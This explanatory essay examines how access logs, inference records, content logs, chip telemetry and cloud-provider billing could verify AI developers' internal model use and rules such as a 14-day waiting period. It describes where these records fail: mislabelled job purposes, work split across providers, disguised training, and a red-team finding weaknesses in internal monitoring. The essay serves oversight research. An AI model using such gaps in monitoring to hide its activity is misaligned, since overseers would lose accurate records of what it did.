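# Audit Trails and Compute Telemetry as Evidence of How AI Developers Use Their Own Models

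## What records the internal use of an AI model leaves

An audit trail is a dated list of who did what on a computer system. Compute telemetry is a set of measurements of the hardware's power draw, utilization (how busy the chips are), memory use and network traffic. Both matter to AI governance because the companies that build the most advanced models also use them in-house to write code, run experiments and help build the next model, often before anyone outside can try them. An outsider who wants to know how a company used a model last month can question the staff or look at these records.

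An AI model is a very large set of numbers called weights. Training is the computation that changes the weights, and inference is the computation that runs the finished model to produce output, such as an answer or a piece of code. Internal use is mostly inference, but it can lead to training, as when an AI agent (a model that uses tools to work through a task over many steps) launches a training experiment of its own.

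Internal use is a developer's use of its own model inside the company, by staff or by AI agents, whether or not the company also sells the model. Three papers define it more narrowly. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) includes only systems that are unavailable outside the organization that built them. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) adds released models that staff run with stronger capabilities, wider access or weaker safety filters. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) defines it by task and includes any model that does privileged work, such as AI research or generating training data, even when customers can use it too. The wide definition works best for a discussion of records because internal use leaves much the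 same traces in the company's own systems before and after a model goes on sale.

Internal use of a model produces no launch date, price list, customer invoices or public complaints from users, all of which follow when a company sells access. Kwon and Casper conclude that outsiders learn only what the company chooses to disclose. They also point to a circular problem in the law, because a regulator with the power to demand documents must first know that there is a system to ask about. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities, was available inside the company from February 24, 2026, six weeks before Anthropic announced it on April 7. Delaney and colleagues could give the February date because Anthropic had published it in the model's system card, the document in which a developer describes a model's tests and risks. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for roughly six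 months before launching it.

A company that charges by usage has to count what its customers use, but no customer pays for internal runs, so the company can largely choose how carefully to count them.

### One overnight job, record by record

Suppose an engineer at an AI company goes home at seven in the evening and leaves an agent to speed up the code that feeds data to the training runs, test the changes, and have a report ready by morning. The agent runs on a model that the company has not released. A large computing cluster can produce all of the records described below.

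When an engineer signs in, the company's identity system adds an entry to the access log, which records which person, account or program reached a model, and when. The developer's security team normally keeps this log, sometimes together with an outside firm that supplies the sign-in service. The log can establish that a particular account reached the model on a particular date, and counting the accounts gives the size of the group with access. It shows little about what happens after sign-in. An agent left to work overnight keeps using the credential it received at the start, and if several agents share one account, the log cannot distinguish between them.

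The agent then works in rounds. In each round, it sends the model the task and everything that has happened so far, receives an instruction such as a test to run, carries it out and adds the result to the text. The server can write an inference-job record for each request, listing the model version, account, start and end times, hardware and number of tokens processed (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word). If the job takes 600 rounds and the text averages 60,000 tokens, the server will log 36 million tokens of input and perhaps 300,000 of output. Most of that input repeats text from the previous round, and servers commonly reuse stored results instead of computing them again, so the token count can badly overstate the work. Charnock and colleagues want developers to report what share of their internal inference goes to internally deployed models, and would accept a count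 in arithmetic operations, chip-hours or tokens. With jobs like this one, the reported share could vary considerably depending on the unit.

A metadata log contains such entries but not the text of prompts and outputs. The developer holds this log, and if the developer reaches the model through a cloud company's service, the cloud company may have one too. The entries do not show what the work was for, and the developer chooses the label that identifies the model version. A researcher who loads the weights directly onto a group of chips, without going through the request server, leaves no entry in the log.

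That researcher would still appear in the records of the job scheduler, the program that assigns chips on a shared cluster. The scheduler's operator, often the developer, has an entry for each job that lists the account, the number of chips, and the start and end times. These entries cover only part of the overnight task. The model runs on a standing block of chips that answers requests from the whole company, and the scheduler has a single entry for that block, perhaps weeks old, that doesn't identify the engineer. But when the agent starts a short training run at two in the morning to check its faster code, that run gets its own entry. Whether anyone can later tell that an agent submitted it depends on whether the agent had its own account or used the engineer's.

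To learn the purpose of the work, someone has to read the content log, which keeps the prompts, the outputs, the tool calls and any reasoning the model wrote down. The log could show, for example, that an engineer wanted faster training code rather than a repair to the billing page. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) argue in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that AI systems' work is easier to audit than a person's because the systems leave logs, written reasoning and other intermediate output. This advantage lasts only as long as the developer keeps the text, and the developer has good reasons not to share it. Charnock and colleagues note that even a description of which tasks the models do can expose proprietary workflows; the full text would expose much more. A complete transcript is still not a full account of the work, because written reasoning can omit what actually drove a decision,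 and the engineer may have settled the real aim of the job with a colleague in a conversation that was never logged.

AI accelerators, the specialized processors that run these models, have counters for utilization, power, temperature and memory, which monitoring software can read every few seconds. Whoever operates the hardware, which may be the developer or a cloud company, can collect the readings. They would show that the chips were busy and their memory was full at a given time, but not which model was running or for whom. Inference servers also process many people's requests together in batches, so the readings do not isolate one person's use.

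Network equipment counts the data that passes through it, and can log which machine connected to which, when, and how many bytes moved. Whoever runs the network holds these logs. One round of the agent's loop sends at most a few hundred kilobytes of text, far less than the traffic among chips that share the work of one large model. After an incident, the logs could show investigators that the agent's workspace contacted the company's code repository or a machine outside the company, though encryption normally hides what the machines exchanged.

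The last record comes from the electricity meter, which the utility or the building's owner reads. It usually gives the consumption of a whole site or hall, often in 15-minute steps. Nobody could find the overnight job in that figure, because a server with eight modern accelerators draws somewhere around 10 kilowatts, about 0.01% of the power of a 100-megawatt site, and would have been running anyway.

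Records become less detailed from the content log down to the meter, but more likely to be held by someone other than the developer. A verifier, the outside party that checks the operator's account of its computing, can partly make up for the lost detail by comparing layers, a method called compute accounting. If the chips on a site could have supplied far more chip-hours than the declared jobs explain, the verifier has reason to ask about the difference.

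### The rules such records would test

How much of this evidence a verifier needs depends on the rule. One kind of rule forbids internal use of a new model until the developer has assessed its safety. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), outlines possible American legislation that would require companies to complete a risk assessment each time they begin training a new frontier model (one at the leading edge of capability) or deploying it internally. A verifier could not just compare the date of the assessment with the dates in the access log, because safety testing is itself a use of the model, so even an honest company would have entries from before the assessment was finished. According to Charnock and colleagues, Anthropic set aside 24 hours to stress-test Mythos Preview's alignment before opening the model to wide internal use. The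 verifier would instead look for when the number of accounts using the model jumped, and who was using it before then.

Another kind of rule would cap automated research by limiting the compute a company may use for AI research and development. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, favors such caps, and Eli Lifland (2026) sets out its disagreement with Amodei over them in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. Enforcing a cap depends more on knowing how much compute was used than on knowing when. Chan and colleagues rate the distribution of compute among the more straightforward things for a company to track, but somebody still has to decide which jobs count as research. The overnight task would add to the total twice, once for the agent's inference and once for the training run it launched.

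Amodei suggests a legal waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, during which a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve the capabilities of future frontier models. Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a shorter period as an experiment. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not apply it to "research aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models", according to the wording quoted in Olle Häggström's *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). Amodei said the period may grow, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving itself* (2026).

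Lifland calls the effect of a 14-day wait non-negligible. By the group's modeling, a wait that stayed in force throughout the period of rapid AI-driven progress would delay full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks, and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Häggström finds the offer hopelessly small, since even six generations of models would add up to only 84 days. The wait is a good test case for records whatever its size, because it has a defined length and public wording.

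If the overnight job ran on day nine of the wait, the request log would show that the new model ran for hours that night under the account of an engineer who works on training infrastructure. Whether that was a breach depends on whether writing faster data-feeding code counts as research aimed at improving future models. Amodei lists writing code for filtering data among the mundane things that AI companies have used models for over the years, and places it at the opposite end of the scale from a model that builds its own successor. A company lawyer could argue that the engineer's job is close to the filtering code, and a critic could answer that faster training runs are how better models come about. Only the content log would show them what the job was. If it had been a safety test, which the wait allows, the login, the chip counters and the meter might have looked the same. A flat ban on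 any use for 14 days would be far easier to check, because one dated request would prove a breach, but it would also stop the safety testing.

The 14-day period begins after training, and the scheduler's entry for the last training job seems the natural evidence of when training ended. Charnock and colleagues quote Anthropic's description of Mythos Preview as "widely used internally during the later stages of its development", so staff can be relying on a model before its training ends. The wording that sets the 14-day period leaves the status of this earlier use unclear.

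People outside a company can also ask about its internal use of a model only after a delay. If a 14-day wait had started the day Mythos Preview became available inside Anthropic, it would have ended on March 10, four weeks before the company announced the model. An outsider checking after the announcement whether Anthropic had kept to the wait would have needed records at least four weeks old.

### Who should hold the evidence

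Charnock and colleagues concede that an outsider without access to the models and the systems around them will find it hard to confirm a developer's written reports about its internal use. As one remedy, Amodei wants evaluators inside the company with roughly the access of an employee, and Anthropic has begun working with some. These evaluators would still need records of anything that happened before they arrived or while they were looking elsewhere.

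There are four main views on where evidence of internal use should come from. The first is that developers should keep detailed usage records and open them to evaluators or regulators. The second is that the evidence should come from cloud providers, which rent out computing and have their own records. The third is that it should come from power meters and network taps that the developer does not control. The fourth is that none of these records is reliable enough to base a rule on.

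The disagreement is partly about trust and partly about facts that people can test. Can telemetry distinguish training from inference, and would it reveal internal use that a company never declared? Is metadata enough, or must someone keep the prompts and outputs? How easily can a developer alter or remove entries from its logs, and can anyone make such changes detectable? How long must the records be kept, given that the first question about a two-week window may come months after it closes?

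## The case for usage records kept by the developer

The developer's own systems contain the lists that match an account name to an employee, a version label in a log to a particular set of weights, and a job to the project it was for. Outsiders cannot make these matches from a cloud company's records or an electricity meter. They may be able to catch a false claim about how much computing took place, but they need the developer's records to learn which model ran, for whom and for what purpose.

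Outsiders currently get what companies decide to publish. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes the empirical evidence on automated AI research as almost fully dependent on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies". *When AI builds itself*, from the developer Anthropic, similarly argues that public benchmarks measure what a model can do, but only direct evidence from inside companies can show how much it speeds up AI development.

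Publishing more would not be enough if companies still chose the questions. Anthropic's model cards and risk reports run to hundreds of pages, and Amodei conceded in September 2026 that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, takes this as an admission that a long report can still be incomplete. A fixed reporting form removes some of that choice. If every developer must report how many accounts can reach its strongest unreleased model, readers will notice a blank, or a number that triples in a quarter. Delaney and colleagues would also have companies explain each category of evidence they leave out, because readers otherwise cannot tell a deliberate omission from a gap in the assessment.

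### What the proposals ask for

Charnock and colleagues offer the most complete form, with fifteen questions in four categories.

The capabilities questions cover how internal models relate to released ones, how the internal models score on a few benchmarks, and what share of internal inference they account for. The answers would help outsiders judge how fast a company is progressing. They could also alert competitors to a new training run long before release, or lead those competitors to shift more of their own compute to internal research.

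The usage questions cover which tasks the models do, how long they run without human steering, and what share of changes to the training pipeline a human expert reviews. The answers give an idea of how much damage an internal accident could do. A company might fear exposing its workflows, or getting bad press if it turns out that people check very little.

Under safety mitigations, a developer would describe its monitoring and logging and how it has tested them. Outside experts can then find weaknesses. A staff member of METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. The developer's description could also help someone evade the monitors.

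The governance questions cover who has access, which uses the company prohibits and how it reviews its rules. The answers are relevant to insider risk and to how few people control a powerful system. But a company that must publish its findings may look less hard for problems.

For most of these risks, Charnock and colleagues propose that developers give the public a general summary and give regulators or trusted evaluators the sensitive details. Developers would report every 90 days, or sooner after a significant change. They argue that developers would have little incentive to mislead, because a written report can be held against its author if the truth comes out later. This argument is reasonable for large lies but weaker for small ones, which may never be discovered.

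Many of the questions call for a description rather than a count. Of the paper's four top-priority disclosures, only the share of pipeline changes with human review would require a company to count anything. The paper gives lower priority to the question of how long each internal deployment has been running. That may be sensible for a general risk report, but anyone checking a waiting period needs the start date first. The inference figure is also incomplete, because it is a mean over the month before publication. In a 90-day cycle it leaves out about 60 days, so two weeks of heavy use early in the quarter would not affect it.

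The report by Delaney and colleagues, published by the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, recommends that developers report additional figures. These include the compute used for experiments designed and coded by AI models alongside that used for experiments designed and coded by people, and spending on inference for AI research alongside researchers' salaries. A company would have to record who designed each experiment to split compute that way. The overnight job described earlier would make the split inaccurate if the agent launched its training run from the engineer's account. Developers would also report the number of people at each level of access, in a confidential annex for the regulator, because details of access controls could help a malicious insider. Reports would be due quarterly, and within 14 days of any change that undermined the developer's earlier argument that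 internal use was safe.

A company can also keep material without disclosing it, in case an investigator needs it. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) draws on fields such as aviation, where investigators trace an accident back through a chain of causes. It recommends that developers retain activity logs, documentation of the system and information about the tools an agent used, and hand them over on request. In one of its examples, a customer-service agent normally looks up a person's order history, but gives generic advice when a limit on the number of lookups blocks it. An investigator who read only the conversation would see poor advice, and would need the tool log to find the failed lookup. Similarly, if an internal agent damaged a training run after misreading an error message, an investigator would need the tool log to see that message.

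Keeping usage records exposes less than disclosing them, because the records stay inside the company until someone asks for them. For the same reason, keeping records is little help with internal use that no outsider has heard of.

Someone must also test whether the logging works. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) propose giving that job to internal auditors, who report to the board instead of to the managers they examine. The auditors would check, in live systems, whether the logs capture the interactions that matter. For instance, they could compare the job scheduler with the request log and ask about any group of chips that was running a model without logging requests. Such findings would stay valid longer than the results of a model test, because logging and access controls change more slowly than models do. Ordinary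 IT auditors also already have most of the skills needed. However, in-house auditors work for the company they audit. Gomez and colleagues favor a mixed team, with a chief audit executive on the staff and specialists from outside.

### What developers already record and publish

Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals with target dates, sets a goal close to what these proposals would need. By January 1, 2027, Anthropic aims to have comprehensive, centralized records of all its critical AI development activities, and to use AI to search them for security threats and worrying behavior by human and AI insiders. The company calls this an "eyes on everything" state. It has also begun to sign its internal token traffic cryptographically so that it can detect alterations.

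With records like these in one place, an investigator could follow a job from login to finished code without requesting logs from a dozen teams. But the company set the goal for its own security, and the goal doesn't include a promise to show the records to anyone outside. The company also decides which activities are "critical". The roadmap can change too. In May 2026, Anthropic removed its data-retention item. It had finished an internal report on retention and was starting a major project on retention for certain future models, but chose not to set a public deadline.

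Some outsiders should get to see such records anyway. In September 2026, Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which reports how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee its agents, and how it allocates compute. Anthropic plans to have embedded evaluators monitor these figures, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams.

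The first figure drew the most attention. Campbell (2026) reported it for the technology site Engadget in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. It applies to August 2026, up from below 1% in February. The estimate is based on ratings by Anthropic's own models, not a count of log entries. A request log can give the number of runs or tokens, but a rater deciding whether Claude or a person led a piece of research has to know who chose the experiment and who changed course when it failed. That requires records with content, such as transcripts or code changes. To check the 26%, an evaluator would need a sample of those records and the rating model's instructions, and would then have to see whether human raters agreed.

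Anthropic's other statistics come from other kinds of record and are hard to compare. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that Claude writes more than 80% of the company's production code, and more than 90% of all its code by the leadership's estimate. Developers there produced eight times as much code in the second quarter of 2026 as before coding agents arrived, though Anthropic said this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. When the company surveyed 130 employees in March, their median estimate was that Mythos Preview had multiplied their output by four, and the company thought the real number was somewhat lower. The eightfold figure is based on lines of code and the fourfold figure on employees' opinions, and they use different baselines. A standard form would therefore have to specify the record and the counting rule as well as the question.

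Other developers have published less quantitative evidence. OpenAI has said that its researchers used Codex, its coding agent, to monitor and debug a training run for Codex itself, but it did not say how much they used it. According to Charnock and colleagues, four developers (OpenAI, Meta, Google and Anthropic) have let METR use their strongest internal models for a risk report covering all four. Such access lets an evaluator test what a model can do but does not show how the developer's staff have used it.

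The public may learn little even when an outside evaluator has access to internal evidence. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic let METR examine internal evidence but redacted most of what METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could speed up other developers. METR kept the right to say that redactions had happened and whether its findings depended on them, and it listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Charnock and colleagues recommend roughly this arrangement, in which the evaluator sees the details and everyone else gets a summary, but the public then has to trust METR's reading. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another evaluator with the same access might have read it differently.

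### Checking the 14-day wait

Anthropic's promise, as Häggström quotes it, covers only models that advance the frontier. The company would first have to state on record that a model advances the frontier, because log entries cannot establish this. The rest of the check could use six log fields.

| Field | What it would establish | How to check it without reading prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Model identifier, computed from the weights, and the model it derives from | That the new model or a close variant ran | Compute the identifier again from the stored weights |
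| End of the last training job | When the 14 days began | Job scheduler |
| Start and end of each run | That the run fell inside the 14 days | Chip utilization readings |
| Account, team, and whether a person or an agent used it | Who ran the model | Sign-in system and staff list |
| Destination of the output | Whether code or data went into the training systems | History of the code repository and data store |
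| Purpose | Whether the work was research aimed at better models | None |

Suppose training ends at noon on March 1, so the wait lasts until noon on March 15. The checker pulls every run of the new model from that period. The search has to include variants, because a copy of the weights saved a day before training ended would have a different identifier but almost the same abilities. Suppose the search finds 6,000 runs. Teams with no part in building models made 1,000 of them. The other 5,000 came from evaluators and research engineers and are all labeled "safety testing".

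The destination field would reveal the most obvious breach. If the new model wrote code on March 9 and an engineer added it to the training repository that night, the two entries together would show that the model's work went into the next model. The checker should go by the date the model wrote the code, since an engineer could wait until March 16 to add it. Similarly, someone could save the model's outputs during an evaluation and train on them a month later, and only a record of where the training data came from would connect the two. If an engineer asked the model for advice and then typed the change by hand, the log would show a request and, separately, an ordinary edit by a person.

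The purpose field is the weakest of the six. Software fills in the other five, and another system can confirm each of them. A person or an agent picks the purpose, probably from a menu before the job starts, and whoever picks it wants the job to run. One label also has to cover the whole job, even though an agent that starts on a safety test may spend much of its time speeding up a slow data loader.

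Even an honest label may not help distinguish a test from a breach. Delaney and colleagues want developers to report what fraction of software tasks a model can solve in the company's own codebase. To measure that, evaluators have to have the new model work on real engineering problems, possibly including the training code. If the company opened the model to wide internal use on the day training ended, the report with this measurement could be due within the same 14 days. The test and the breach would then look the same in the log until somebody used the resulting code.

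The checker could read the content of a sample of runs. If 50 of the 5,000 had a false label, a random sample of 200 would have about an 87% chance of including at least one of them. If only five did, the chance would fall to about 18%. Five long agent runs could be enough to finish a useful piece of research. These figures assume that the company still has the text, that no runs are missing from the log, and that the checker would recognize capabilities research when reading it.

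A developer could make the purpose field matter less by restricting access in advance. For the two weeks, only evaluation accounts would have access to the new model, and those accounts could not write to the training code or save outputs where a training job could use them. The checker would then examine a short list of permissions and exceptions instead of 5,000 stated purposes. Staff would lose some harmless uses of the model during that time, and an evaluator could still tell a colleague on the training team what a test showed.

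## The case for cloud providers as independent record-keepers

Many AI developers rent at least part of their computing, and a company that rents out chips has to keep its own records to bill its customers. Even if a developer's staff mislabel a job, they cannot change the provider's record of how many servers the developer rented and for how long. A verifier with both sets of records can therefore look for discrepancies.

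The proposal to use these records for oversight comes from *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024). The paper uses the term "compute provider" for any firm that supplies large-scale computing for AI, including one that supplies it only to its own staff. It models compute providers' role on that of banks, which governments require to check who their customers are, keep records and look into suspicious payments. Few companies can host the most advanced AI work, so a regulator would have far fewer compute providers to deal with than banks.

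Under the proposal, a provider would have four roles. As a securer, it would protect model weights and other secrets from theft. As a record-keeper, it would keep high-level information about who used which hardware, so that investigators could consult it after an incident. As a verifier, it would compare a customer's statements with its usage, for instance when a developer says it trained several small models but the hardware readings look like one large training run. As an enforcer, it could deny computing power to a customer that broke the rules.

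Record-keeping is the least demanding role for a cloud provider, which already collects most of the data for billing and maintenance. The provider would often hand over records only in response to a legal demand. Heim and colleagues think requiring providers to keep these records matters most when a developer may be breaking the law and has not kept adequate records itself.

Their paper concentrates on training, but later work extends the idea to inference. *Beyond Training* (2026) points out that the companies that allocate training clusters also serve inference requests, so the same duties could in principle cover both. It also reports the objection that anyone can download an open-weight model (one whose weights the developer has published) and run it almost anywhere, so its use does not have to pass through a few large clouds. This is a serious problem for monitoring the public's use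 of AI, but it matters less for internal use of an unreleased model, because only the developer has the weights and serving a whole company takes many chips.

### What the provider's records show

A provider can collect all of the following without reading a customer's code or data.

| Record | Amount of work | Type of work | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity (legal name, payment details, login addresses) | Nothing | At most, the customer's line of business | Which employee or agent used the model |
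| Bill | An upper limit | Whether the customer rented hardware suited to AI | Whether the chips were busy or idle |
| Chip-hours in use | A fair estimate, given utilization readings | Little | Which model ran |
| Cluster layout | The largest single job the chips could run | Whether the links are fast enough for large-scale training | What the customer actually ran |
| Network volume | A rough guide | Some difference between training and inference | The content, if the customer encrypts it |
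| Power draw | A rough guide, after calibration | Some difference between training and inference | Which model ran, and for whom |

Heim and colleagues based their assessment on providers' privacy policies and on interviews with six commercial providers. They judge that billing data would be very hard or impossible for a customer to alter. Identity details are easier to fake. A customer could also disguise its power and network patterns, but this would probably make its work run less efficiently.

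The bill often gives only an upper limit on how much computing a developer used, because of how providers sell it. They may charge for a server by the second or the hour, or reserve it for one customer for months. A developer with a long reservation pays the same whether its chips are busy or idle. The overnight agent described earlier would probably have added nothing to the bill.

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) gives a formula for a closer estimate, which multiplies each chip's peak speed by its utilization, the seconds it was active and the number of chips. If a developer runs 10,000 chips for 14 days at 40% utilization, and each chip has a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations per second, the total is about 4.8 × 10²⁴ operations. A provider without utilization readings might assume anything from 20% to 60%, which gives a range of 2.4 to 7.3 × 10²⁴. Even an exact total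 would not show what the developer used the chips for.

The same paper would have providers report each customer's total to the American government twice a year. Its focus is export controls, where a half-year total may be enough to show that a restricted customer got too much computing. Such a total would also help enforce a cap on research compute, because a developer could not declare fewer chip-hours than it had rented. It would not help anyone check a 14-day wait, which would require the provider to keep daily or hourly readings.

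Thresholds for large inference jobs have a similar problem. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) suggests that providers alert regulators when someone uses more compute to run a model, by some margin, than the developer used to train it. If the model in the example took 10²⁶ operations to train, the developer's 10,000 chips would need about 290 days to match that figure. The proposal also exempts trusted parties, and a model's own developer would probably be among the first to ask for that status. A provider could instead watch for unusual jumps in inference. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) leaves open whether dangerous uses would be large enough to stand out, and they would stand out even less at a company that runs its own models all day.

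Provider records could be more useful for establishing when the 14 days began. A large training run keeps thousands of chips working at a steady rate and exchanging data in regular patterns. When the run stops, the provider should see a change in traffic and power draw, and could date the end of the run without relying on the developer's job scheduler. This works only if the provider can recognize training from its readings and the developer does not immediately start another run on the same chips.

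*Workload Intelligence* (Huang, Parayil and colleagues, 2025) gives a less optimistic account of what providers know. It describes cloud workloads as largely opaque to the platform, which typically sees only the type of virtual machine (a software-defined share of a server) the customer chose and perhaps a tag allowing the provider to interrupt it. The accounts differ partly because Heim and colleagues list physical measurements that a provider can take, while Huang and colleagues cover what customers tell the platform about their work. A provider that assembles a 10,000-chip cluster for one developer also knows much more about that customer than about an ordinary one, but it would still have to guess what the work was for. Huang and colleagues propose a channel for customers and platforms to exchange such information, mainly to cut costs. A developer could use a similar channel to declare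 a job's purpose, but the declaration would be no more reliable than the label in the developer's own log.

Confidential computing might narrow this gap by using a protected part of the processor to let a customer prove one fact about a job, such as that it ran a particular safety evaluation, without revealing its code or data. Heim and colleagues cautioned in 2024 that nobody had fully validated these techniques in production. Proof that a safety evaluation ran would also not show whether the developer used the model for something else on other servers.

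### Whether the provider is independent

Some of the largest providers have invested in the developers they host. Microsoft has a stake in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have stakes in Anthropic. Heim and colleagues concede that close ties create "unusually strong incentives to collude on false reporting", since the provider and the developer both profit from fast progress. They suggest extra outside scrutiny, a whistleblower scheme, licenses for providers and, if necessary, antitrust limits on the partnerships.

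Ordinary bookkeeping also offers some protection. The provider bills the developer for chip-hours, and the invoice is recorded as revenue in the provider's accounts and a cost in the developer's. To hide a large block of computing, the two companies would have to falsify matching entries and get them past two sets of auditors. But the utilization and network readings don't go into anyone's accounts, and a friendly provider could stop collecting them.

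A cloud provider can also compete with the developer whose computing it records. Google, for example, rents computing to Anthropic and develops its own models. That gives Google a reason not to cover for Anthropic, but it also gives Anthropic a reason to stop Google from collecting detailed telemetry on its work. A developer in this position might accept the collection more easily if the telemetry went to an evaluator and the provider's AI researchers had no access to it.

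The argument from independence fails when the developer and the provider are one company, as with Google's own models or Meta's, because the cloud records are then the developer's own. Heim and colleagues still want to count these companies as compute providers, so that none can escape the rules by calling its compute use internal. They admit that verification is weaker here and suggest direct inspections, perhaps modeled on how financial regulators treat corporations that run their own banks. They also favor a registry of chip sales, which an inspector could use to estimate roughly how many chips a company should have.

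More developers may end up in this position. In October 2026, Anthropic added goals for data center and platform security to its roadmap, explaining that these areas matter more "as our own datacenter buildout and bare-metal deployments ramp up". The update includes no figures. If Anthropic eventually had many chips in its own buildings, it could use those for internal work and serve customers from rented chips. The cloud providers' records would then be accurate but contain almost nothing about internal use.

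A cloud provider can see less when it rents out bare-metal servers. In an ordinary rental, the provider's software runs underneath the customer's and can take readings, such as utilization, from each server. On a bare-metal server, the customer is responsible for all the software, so the provider may lose the utilization readings. But the provider still controls the network, knows how many servers it supplied and for how long, and can measure their power use from outside.

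Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, draw a similar distinction between two kinds of evader. A cloud tenant controls its own programs but not the provider's underlying software or the hardware. A company that operates its own hardware controls the full software stack, so it could switch off the readings or falsify them unless something in the chips prevented it. A bare-metal tenant falls between the two. A verifier could partly address this by contract, for example by requiring the provider to keep power and network readings for any large bare-metal rental.

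### Splitting work among providers

Even an honest provider knows only about its own customers. A developer could hide a large training run by dividing it among several clouds, so that no single provider handled a reportable amount of compute. Researchers call this compute structuring, after the practice of splitting a large bank transaction to avoid an automatic report.

Heim and colleagues argue that a well-chosen reporting threshold would make it impractical for a developer to avoid reporting by splitting a training run among providers. Each new generation of models has usually needed about ten times as much training compute as the one before. If the threshold is just above the current generation, a developer would have to spread the next one over more than ten providers, and few companies could supply even one of those shares. A developer might also train part of a model with one provider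 and then move to another. To catch this, a provider should record how fast a customer uses compute as well as how much they use in total.

New training methods weaken this argument. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) reports that algorithms in which groups of chips synchronize less often have made it significantly more feasible to split a training run, though it describes the likelihood of anyone trying as uncertain. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), startups have used this approach to train models with up to 10 billion weights across continents, which is still far below the frontier. A provider might notice a steady exchange of data with addresses at other clouds, but it would probably need the other providers' records to recognize the traffic as part of a single training run.

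Pooling those records raises antitrust and confidentiality concerns, because each provider would be telling its competitors about its customers. Heim and colleagues suggest a privacy-preserving exchange. Rahman and Tajdari point out that pooling also requires each provider to be able to recognize training on its own machines. If customers can disguise training, pooling the records will not reveal it.

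Inference is much easier to split than training. Each copy of a model answers requests on its own, so a developer can run a thousand copies with one provider and a thousand with another without connecting them. Rules on internal use may also apply at any scale. A developer could break a 14-day wait with a few servers, so it would not need ten providers to hide the breach. Splitting is not suspicious either, since Anthropic already uses both Amazon and Google for ordinary business reasons.

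For internal use, it would be better to have the developer declare every provider it uses and every site of its own than to try to detect work secretly split among providers. Each provider would confirm its compute total to the verifier, who would compare the sum with the developer's declared jobs. Providers would not have to share anything with one another. The developer could leave a provider off the list, but it would then have to hide the contract and the payments. It would also have to copy the model to that provider. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte. The provider it was copied from could log a transfer of that size, though it could not tell the weights from any other large encrypted file.

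*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* also describes a more basic objection by a critic named Mueller, who regards AI compute as just distributed computing and argues that governing it would require total control of the world's computing infrastructure. This is a strong argument against trying to stop anyone anywhere from building a powerful model, but a verifier interested in a handful of known companies needs records only from them and their suppliers.

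### What American law requires

American rules for cloud providers have focused on foreign customers, and several never took effect. Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023 and rescinded in January 2025, came closest to what Heim and colleagues wanted. It required developers to report training runs of more than 10²⁶ operations and owners of very large clusters to report the clusters' locations. It also called for cloud providers to report foreign customers who trained large models. Heim and colleagues wanted to extend the providers' role to domestic developers, but the order had American developers report on themselves and did not ask their providers to confirm the reports.

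A year earlier, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had proposed a rule, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), that would have required cloud providers to verify the identity of all their foreign customers and report large training runs. The AGORA database of AI laws and policies lists the rule as neither enacted nor finalized in its entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*.

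The draft had many critics. Cloud companies complained about the cost and said that sophisticated customers would fool them with fake identities, according to the cybersecurity news site The Record. *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, also predicted that the rules would be ineffective. These objections have some force against a scheme that covers every foreign customer, including someone who rents one server for an afternoon, but much less against record-keeping on frontier developers. A company that rents tens of thousands of chips is hard to disguise, and the provider already knows who the customer is when a developer uses its own models internally.

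The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Comments on Commerce Dept. KYC NPRM* (2024) argued that the reporting duty ignored the Stored Communications Act, which requires the government to get a subpoena, court order or warrant before obtaining customer records. It also warned that collections of identity data would attract hackers. Heim and colleagues' version would avoid most of these problems because it covers only companies above a high compute threshold, and the provider could keep the records until a regulator made a proper legal demand for them. The threshold would also exempt most of the small and medium-sized companies represented in *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024).

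The government has since turned to export controls. BIS had held since 2009 that renting out computing power was not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company could therefore rent chips abroad that it could not buy. The House voted 369–22 in January 2026 to let BIS regulate such rentals, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). The bill was still moving through Congress in late July, when the law firm Freshfields discussed it in *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026).

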